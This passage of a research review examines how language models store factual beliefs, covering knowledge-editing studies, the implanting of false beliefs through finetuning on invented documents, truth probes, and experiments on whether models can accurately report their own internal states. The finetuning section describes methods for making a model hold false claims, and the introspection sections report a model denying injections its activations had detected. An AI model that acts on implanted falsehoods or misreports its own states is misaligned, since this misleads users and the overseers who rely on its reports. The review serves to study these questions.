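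| What the question tests | Example after the edit | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| A logical consequence | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | 26.5% |
| A fact about the new answer | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 37.9% |
| The edited fact, reached through another subject | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 37.7% |
| A property that should not change | Who is Prince's mother? | 37.6% |

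Average accuracy across all the tests ranged from 38 to 66 percent, depending on the model and editing method. Models were less accurate on the logical consequences of an edit when its subject was well known. For ROME in GPT-J, accuracy on these consequences was 53.8 percent for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because popular subjects have more related facts that need to change.

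The edits carried over well to other names for the same entity, with at least 86.8 percent accuracy in every setting. For example, after an edit to "Prince", the model should give the same new answer for "Prince Roger Nelson". This is some of the better evidence from editing that models store records, since separate sentences with separate copies of the name would not all have changed. The evidence would be stronger if the test used only names with no words in common, because similar names may produce similar keys.

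The damage to unrelated properties is harder to interpret. Under either format, an edit to Prince's siblings should not change the model's answer about his mother. Yet after the edit, the model answered most questions about unrelated properties wrongly. The most likely cause is ROME itself, which replaces the layer's whole contribution at his name. The errors suggest that answers about Prince's mother and siblings both depend on that contribution, but the edit would also damage separate entries that share a key.

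In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested models on questions that need a chain of two to four facts. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister instead of Boris Johnson, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should also change. They applied up to four edits per chain and counted the model as correct if it answered any of three wordings of the question correctly.

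| GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | Chains answered immediately | Chains answered with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | n/a | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| After ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| After MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

MEMIT is a version of ROME that spreads each change over several layers. Models also struggle to combine facts that they learned from separate documents in ordinary training, so the low scores for immediate answers are weak evidence about how models store facts. The scores with written steps are stronger evidence, because once the model has written "Rishi Sunak", it should be able to look up his wife as usual. It still did only half as well as before the edit.

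A better comparison is with a model given the new fact in its prompt. Cohen and colleagues began the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact. On randomly chosen facts, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA averaged 82.5 percent this way, against 48.7 percent after a ROME edit. The model could evidently work out many of the consequences of a new fact, but it could not use the fact as freely after an edit as when the fact was in the prompt.

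*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates questions whose reasoning starts with the edited fact from those whose reasoning ends with it. A question of the second kind doesn't mention the edited fact's subject, so the model has to work out the subject first and may have passed the edited layer by the time it does. The study also tries writing the same fact into more than one layer, which could help if a model needs a fact at several depths.

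### One model, several patterns of change

The editing method can affect the results as much as the model does. Meng and colleagues used several methods to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL. After two of them, the model also placed the physicist Robert Millikan in medicine. After a third, ROME, it still associated him with astronomy, as it had before the edit. In their larger test, the MEND method reduced correct answers about similar subjects to 37.9 percent, while ROME barely affected them. The model had the same stored beliefs before each edit, so the difference must come from the methods.

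In the 2021 study that used vipers and vertebrates, Hase and colleagues changed a model's beliefs one at a time and graphed which others changed. Many of the links made no sense, and a few beliefs affected a large fraction of all the others. This seems to support the view that models store beliefs neither as separate sentences nor as records about entities, since we would expect such links if unrelated claims share weights and interfere with one another. But the same caution applies here, because a crude edit could produce the same links even in a model that stores unrelated claims separately.

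Researchers could look for shared storage without choosing an editing method. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) studies GradSim, a measure of how similar two gradients are. A gradient here is the direction in which training would change the model's weights to make a particular answer more likely. If a model stores records about entities, the gradients for two facts about Curie should be more alike than the gradients for one fact about her and one about an equally famous chemist. The comparison would have to control for Curie's name, because its presence in both questions about her also makes them similar.

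### Locating a fact and editing it

It is tempting to argue that if changing a layer changes a fact, the layer must have stored it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, showed that this doesn't follow. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used causal tracing to estimate how much each layer contributed to recalling each one. Then they used ROME to edit the facts at different layers, and scored each edit by

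(*p*_after − *p*_before) / (1 − *p*_before)

where *p* is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.99 scores about 0.99.

If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, edits should score higher at layers where tracing finds a large effect. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 percent. ROME's average score exceeded 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, including many layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact. In tests of erasing and strengthening facts, where location might have mattered more, the tracing results added at most about 3 percentage points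 to the variation explained.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model gathers at other layers. They summarise the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Hochman and colleagues found redundant recall paths, and a related explanation is that an edit may succeed by changing a step that recall has to pass through, wherever the fact is stored.

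The number of answers an edit changes doesn't settle whether a model stores sentences or records. An edit that changes only one fact may not have replaced a stored sentence, since the old sentence may still be in the weights, overridden by a new signal. Likewise, an edit that changes many answers may have altered something the model computes from several separate items, rather than a single stored record. A successful edit does show which answers depend on the changed computation. If changing a tower's location also changes the model's answers about directions, nearby sights and reworded questions, those answers all seem to draw on information the model adds at the tower's name. This supports a shared record in the model's activations, but doesn't show how the weights produce it.

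### Which answers ought to change

Tests of ripple effects also depend on knowing what a model should believe after an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that we often don't know this. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. If it learns that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the edit doesn't determine where the prime minister lives instead.

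An edit that supplies only "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" raises the same difficulty, because it doesn't specify whether the tower was moved from Paris or was always in Rome. If it was moved, Paris was still the site of the 1889 exhibition for which Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower. If it was always in Rome, the model would have to revise much of what it believes about the exhibition. An unchanged answer about 1889 is therefore not clearly a mistake.

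The right response also depends on what else the model believes and how much it trusts the source. The model's confidence is ambiguous too, because it could express 80 percent confidence by giving an answer a probability of 0.8 or by always writing "I am 80% sure". An edit could change one without the other. If a model imitates many authors instead of having one set of beliefs, it is also unclear whose belief the edit changes.

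Hase and colleagues trained a model from scratch on sentences generated from a database with known links between properties. For example, people who had studied at a certain school of architecture were more likely to be architects. The researchers could then calculate exactly how probable each claim should be after an edit. The edited model's probabilities consistently differed from the correct ones. This shows that the edits didn't properly update related claims, but a probable occupation is a poor test of how a model stores beliefs, because the model needs a general pattern as well as a fact about the person to infer it. Rewordings, conjunctions and entailed sub-claims are better tests because their answers don't depend on how we interpret the edit.

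### Beliefs implanted with invented documents

Results from narrow edits may not apply to beliefs that a model acquires in training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared narrow edits with synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many invented documents that take a false claim for granted. For each claim, they described a world where it was true, including background and consequences. Another model turned the description into news articles, textbooks and other texts. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

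The 24 main claims ranged from plausible news to obvious falsehoods, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. The researchers also tried AlphaEdit, a recent method of narrow editing, and the best of 20 persuasive prompts for each claim.

One implanted claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see how far the belief spread, the researchers had the model write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. For most claims, both prompting and training on documents affected the model's responses to such tasks. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect or consequence of a claim without the rest.

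Beliefs that came from a prompt often collapsed when challenged, but those from documents mostly survived, even when the researchers told the model it had just learned something false or had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Extra reasoning made little difference in a separate test on Qwen3-32B. The obvious falsehoods were more fragile. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. If a belief must guide many uses, that model only partly believed the law.

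Ordinary truth probes classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. They did the same for prompted claims, even though the model abandoned those under pressure, so the probes evidently didn't measure how firmly it held a belief. The researchers then trained stricter probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements in Llama 3.1 8B. These caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all the ones about events after the model's training data ended and three of five plausible ones about earlier events. Detecting a falsehood this way doesn't show that the model disbelieved it, because the probes may have picked up traces of the invented documents' wording, which included more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages do.

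These results are strong evidence that training can create beliefs, but weaker evidence about how the model stores them. The documents described many consequences of each claim, so the model could have learned each consequence separately. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents spread a belief much better than rewordings of its description, which fits the earlier finding that varied biographies make facts easier to retrieve. The comparison with AlphaEdit is also imperfect, because the researchers had to break each description into single-sentence claims before AlphaEdit could use it.

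A follow-up from November 2026, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trains a model on invented documents, each paired with a prompt stating the relevant claim, to try to make claims in the prompt work like those learned from documents. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from prompting an ordinary model, but weaker under repeated challenge than those from training on documents about one claim. How firmly a model holds a belief seems to depend on whether it learned that particular claim in training, as well as on a general habit of trusting its prompt.

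### Teaching a model only a conjunction

The most direct test would use invented people. Researchers might train a model only on the claim that a fictional woman, Ilse Marrow, was born in Tavenby and plays the cello. They would then ask where she was born, which instrument she plays, and whether a reworded version of the conjunction is true. For other invented people, they would teach the two facts in separate documents and ask about the conjunction.

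| Question | Separate sentences, without inference | Entity record |
|---|---|---|
| Taught the conjunction, asked for one part | Can fail | Succeeds |
| Taught the conjunction, asked for it in other words | Succeeds if the model recognises the wording | Succeeds |
| Taught the parts, asked for the conjunction | Can fail | Succeeds if the model can read both entries |

None of the editing and training studies described here included this test, though other studies may have. They taught models single facts, chains of facts or whole invented worlds, but none taught a conjunction whose parts the model hadn't also seen separately.

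A model that has memorised "Ilse Marrow was born in Tavenby and plays the cello" can complete "Ilse Marrow was born in" by continuing the sentence. Half the training sentences should therefore put the cello first, and the questions should be worded differently from the training sentences. The training text should state the facts in many ways, as in the biography experiments. The researchers could also join the facts about some of the people with "or" instead of "and". A model that then accepted each part as readily as with "and" would be responding to the words in the sentence, not to what it had learned about the person.

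Suppose that, out of 100 invented people, the model accepts the reworded conjunction for 90 but gives the right birthplace for only 70. For at least 20 people, it accepts the conjunction but can't supply the birthplace it contains. If it also rejects false conjunctions, and accepts "Ilse Marrow was born in Tavenby" no more often than it names the town, separate storage becomes a serious explanation. The yes-or-no question about the birthplace is needed because recognising a town is easier than recalling it.

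Success on every question would be less decisive, since a model could store the conjunction as one sentence and infer the parts. To help separate the two explanations, the researchers could follow the training on the conjunction with varied documents that give only a new birthplace, Orrin Bay, and never mention the cello. If the model has one entry for her birthplace, it should now reject "born in Tavenby and plays the cello" and accept "born in Orrin Bay and plays the cello". If it gives Orrin Bay as her birthplace but still accepts the old conjunction, it has kept the conjunction after losing the belief that one of its parts is true.

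## What a model's reports about its own beliefs are worth

Asking a model how it stores its beliefs would be much easier than experimenting on its weights. Models readily answer such questions, but their answers may only repeat what people have written about language models. The value of a self-report depends on whether it concerns what the model believes ("Curie was born in Warsaw"), how confident it is ("I'm 95 percent sure"), or how it stores the belief ("I hold that fact separately from her Nobel Prizes").

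Reporting what one believes takes very little self-knowledge. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) mention a philosophical account according to which people answer "Do I believe that *p*?" by considering whether *p* is true. Similarly, a model asked whether it believes Curie was born in Warsaw can answer by retrieving her birthplace. Reports of confidence require more self-knowledge, but researchers can check them. If a model assigns 80 percent confidence to each of 100 claims, about 80 should be true. Training can reward a model for accuracy in both kinds of report.

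When a model recalls that Curie was born in Warsaw, it gets the fact but no description of the weights that supplied it. It can't learn this from its training text either, because the people who wrote that text didn't know how the model would store anything. A model could therefore be right about Curie, and well calibrated about how likely it is to be right, without having any basis for what it says about storage format.

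### Stated confidence as a measurement

Smolin and Wilder treated a stated probability as a noisy reading of *z*, the hidden degree of belief behind a model's 16 answers to a case. They modelled it as a draw from a beta distribution with mean *z* and variance

*z*(1 − *z*)/(φ + 1)

where φ measures how precise the model's reports are. If *z* is 0.6 and φ is 23, the standard deviation is 0.1, so the model might well say 0.5 on one occasion and 0.7 on another without having changed its mind.

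Smolin and Wilder tested these readings by predicting each of a model's other answers in two ways, from the stated probability alone and from all the remaining answers. They scored the predictions by how often they put two cases in the right order, where guessing scores 0.5. For the best models, the stated probability alone improved on guessing by over 90 percent as much as the full set of answers did. For example, the stated probability might score 0.87 where the full set scored 0.90. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary of the other answers.

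Thirteen of the 16 prompts asked for decisions, and twelve of these expressed four probability thresholds in three ways each. A model might be told to screen a patient if the probability of kidney disease was at least 10 percent, told that missing a case was nine times as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that would win nine points or lose one. Anyone maximising the expected result would make the same choice in all three cases. The strongest models came close to doing this, while weaker ones often needed a higher probability before they would bet. A weak model's stated probability can therefore rank cases correctly and still be a poor guide to when the model will act.

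Even a good measurement of a model's belief may not measure a belief the model had stored. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, then state a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written, so the stated probability partly reflected a belief the model formed while reasoning. In an essay, Wilder asks whether beliefs belong to the base model or to the model together with a particular conversation. This result suggests that the conversation matters a good deal.

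### Facts that a model encodes but doesn't state

A model's answers can also understate what it has learned. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They collected 1,000 answers to each question and added the right one if it was missing. They then paired right answers with wrong ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher.

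One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW also has an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B's candidate answers included two right ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

| How the answers were scored | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Probability that the model produces the answer | 3 of 8 |
| Probability that the model calls the answer true when asked | 5 of 8 |
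| Linear probe on the model's activations | 8 of 8 |

On average, the probe scored 40 percent higher than the best score based on the model's output probabilities. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. In 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Much of this hidden knowledge doesn't count as belief, because it doesn't guide what the model says. But the result shows that a wrong answer, or "I don't know", is weak evidence that a fact is absent from the weights. Calderon and colleagues found that much stronger models also encode facts they fail to recall. The probe read the question and a candidate answer together, so its success is compatible with beliefs being stored either as separate sentences or as records about entities.

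### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

You can tell that you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from your face or what you say. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that outsiders don't have. The usual test in language models is whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model that has learned the same facts about it.

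In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) were among the first to test whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same data. They trained models on questions about their own hypothetical behaviour, such as what the second character of their response to a prompt would be. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 percent of the time. For GPT-4o's behaviour, the figures were 49.4 percent for GPT-4o itself and 36.6 percent for Llama. After further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour better than the old.

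The models failed to predict properties of long responses, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would give way to pressure from a user. Llama scored 74.5 percent, and GPT-4o scored 76.5 percent. Binder and colleagues suspect that the successes came from self-simulation, in which the model works out its response internally and then reads off the property it was asked about. If so, the successes give little reason to trust a model's reports about how it stores beliefs, because a model could predict that it will answer "Warsaw" just by retrieving "Warsaw", however it stores the fact.

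A model may also predict itself well because models predict similar models well, and each model is most similar to itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this in 21 open models that had no special training. They asked each model which of two sentences was better English, for instance, and compared its answers with the probabilities that models assigned to the sentences. A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. After the researchers controlled for similarity, a model's answers gave no extra information about its own probabilities.

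Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, tested whether models could report their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Models that had just written a "crazy" sentence nearly always said that their temperature was high, and those that had written a "factual" one said it was low, whatever the real setting. Models judged their own temperature no better than other models judged it. The researchers compare such reports to those of a patient who learns from a thermometer that they have a fever. The patient may be right, but anyone else could learn the same thing by reading the thermometer.

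Newer results conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behaviour more than other models' explanations did, and *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports privileged access in frontier models. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on claims about themselves and about each other, and neither had any advantage in predicting itself. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable, which seems fair.

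There is some evidence that models have private information about their own factual recall, though it comes from probes and not from the models' own reports. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or another model's. The two generally worked about equally well, partly because models tend to get the same questions right. On factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 percent, but they had none in mathematics. A plausible reason is that models differ in which facts they can retrieve but struggle with the same mathematics problems.

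### Concepts inserted into activations

Researchers can test self-reports more strictly by changing a model's internal state and asking about the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments that Anthropic first published in 2025. Lindsey got a vector for a concept, such as text in capital letters, by subtracting the model's activations for an ordinary prompt from its activations for the same kind of prompt in capitals. He added the vector to the model's residual stream and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. He counted an answer only if the model reported the injection before naming the concept, because otherwise it could have noticed the concept in its own output.

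Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best layer and strength, and produced no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey warns that the model may have made up the rest of its response, such as its description of the thought as "overly intense".

He also sets out four conditions for introspection. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, that influence must not pass through the model's earlier output, and the model must represent the fact that it is in that state. His experiments give only indirect evidence that models meet the last condition. A model that calls itself a transformer because its training taught it to say so meets only the first. Most of what models say about how they store facts could easily come from training in the same way.

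*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 27B, an open model. The researchers tested the model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They also removed the direction in the model's activations that leads it to refuse requests, and tested that version.

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Detected an injection | Detected and named it | False alarms |
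|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 39.5–41.7% | n/a | 42.3% |
| After post-training | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| After post-training, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

In the first row, the model before post-training claimed to detect an injection about 40 percent of the time whether or not there was one, so its claims were not evidence of an injection. The study also found that detecting an injection and naming its concept depend on largely separate mechanisms, so a model may correctly detect an injection but name the wrong concept.

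A model's denials can also mislead. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Introspection* that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters usually denied any injection, even when its activations showed clear signs that it had detected one. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the share of injections the model reported rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

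Some of these tasks may be easier than they look. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations at one of nine sentences and asked the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 which one. Early in training, a linear probe found the sentence 98.3 percent of the time, while the model scored 11.1 percent, no better than chance. By the end of base training, the probe scored 99.1 percent and the model 89.6. The probe did better than chance even on a network with random weights. So the information was easy to extract from the activations, and a model could learn to report it without any broader access to its own workings. The model's score also fell to 37.7 percent when the researchers made the change a few layers later.

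Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept but the researchers did not edit its activations. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, which suggests they were detecting something unusual rather than interference with their own states.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined a study of conflicts between beliefs, in which a prompt might contradict a stored fact by saying that France's capital is Rome. The original researchers had used the model's activations to work out how strongly it favoured each answer, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group. Gemma 3 27B predicted the strength of the stored fact correctly 48 percent of the time, while a simple classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome", or their equivalents, was right 57 percent of the time. The model could therefore have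 achieved its score from the names alone, without consulting its beliefs.

All these experiments test reports about activations, often after a large artificial disturbance. The format of stored beliefs is a fact about the weights, which a model never receives as input. The closest work to a report on format is *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), which trained models to describe their internal features, the results of activation patching, and the effect of removing parts of the input. Models learned to explain themselves better than other models could, even more capable ones. Useful reports about inner workings therefore seem possible, at least for a model trained on the results of experiments on itself.

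### Checking a report about Curie

Suppose a model reports that it stores its beliefs about Curie's birthplace and her Nobel Prizes separately. The report's value as evidence depends on how often the model would give it if it were false. If the model answers "separately" for 90 percent of the pairs of facts that it does store separately and 85 percent of those it keeps in one record, the answer should raise a prior probability of 50 percent only to about 51 percent (0.90/(0.90 + 0.85)). If it gives that answer for only 20 percent of the pairs kept in one record, the probability rises to about 82 percent. To estimate these rates, researchers would need to ask about many pairs, with the options in both orders, and compare the answers with what they find in the model.

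| Evidence | Fits "separately" | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Among equally famous people, knowing someone's birthplace doesn't make the model more likely to know their prizes | The model tends to know both facts or neither |
| Edits | Each fact can change alone, and no edit changes both unless it also stops the model recognising Curie's name | One edit changes both facts, while the model still recognises her name and answers about other people stay the same |
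| Activations | "Warsaw" appears only once the prompt mentions her birth, and the prizes only once it mentions prizes | Both are present at her name, and later layers use them from there |

No single row would be enough, because with either format one fact can change alone or several can fail together. A model could also store the facts separately but combine them at Curie's name. Its weights would then fit the report while its activations contradicted it, so the report would have to specify whether it described the weights or the activations.

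Even if every row matched, the model might have learned the right answer from texts about similar models. To rule this out, researchers could give a second model the same texts and the same training on the first model's reports, then check whether it predicts the results equally well. They could also change how the first model stores some facts, confirm the change with experiments, and ask the model again how it stores them. If its report stays the same, the report doesn't depend on the format it describes.

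The word "separate" could mean several things, so researchers may do better to ask the model to predict the result of one experiment than to ask it about "separate" storage. For example, they could ask what would happen if they swapped Einstein's vector in at Curie's name, and then run the experiment.
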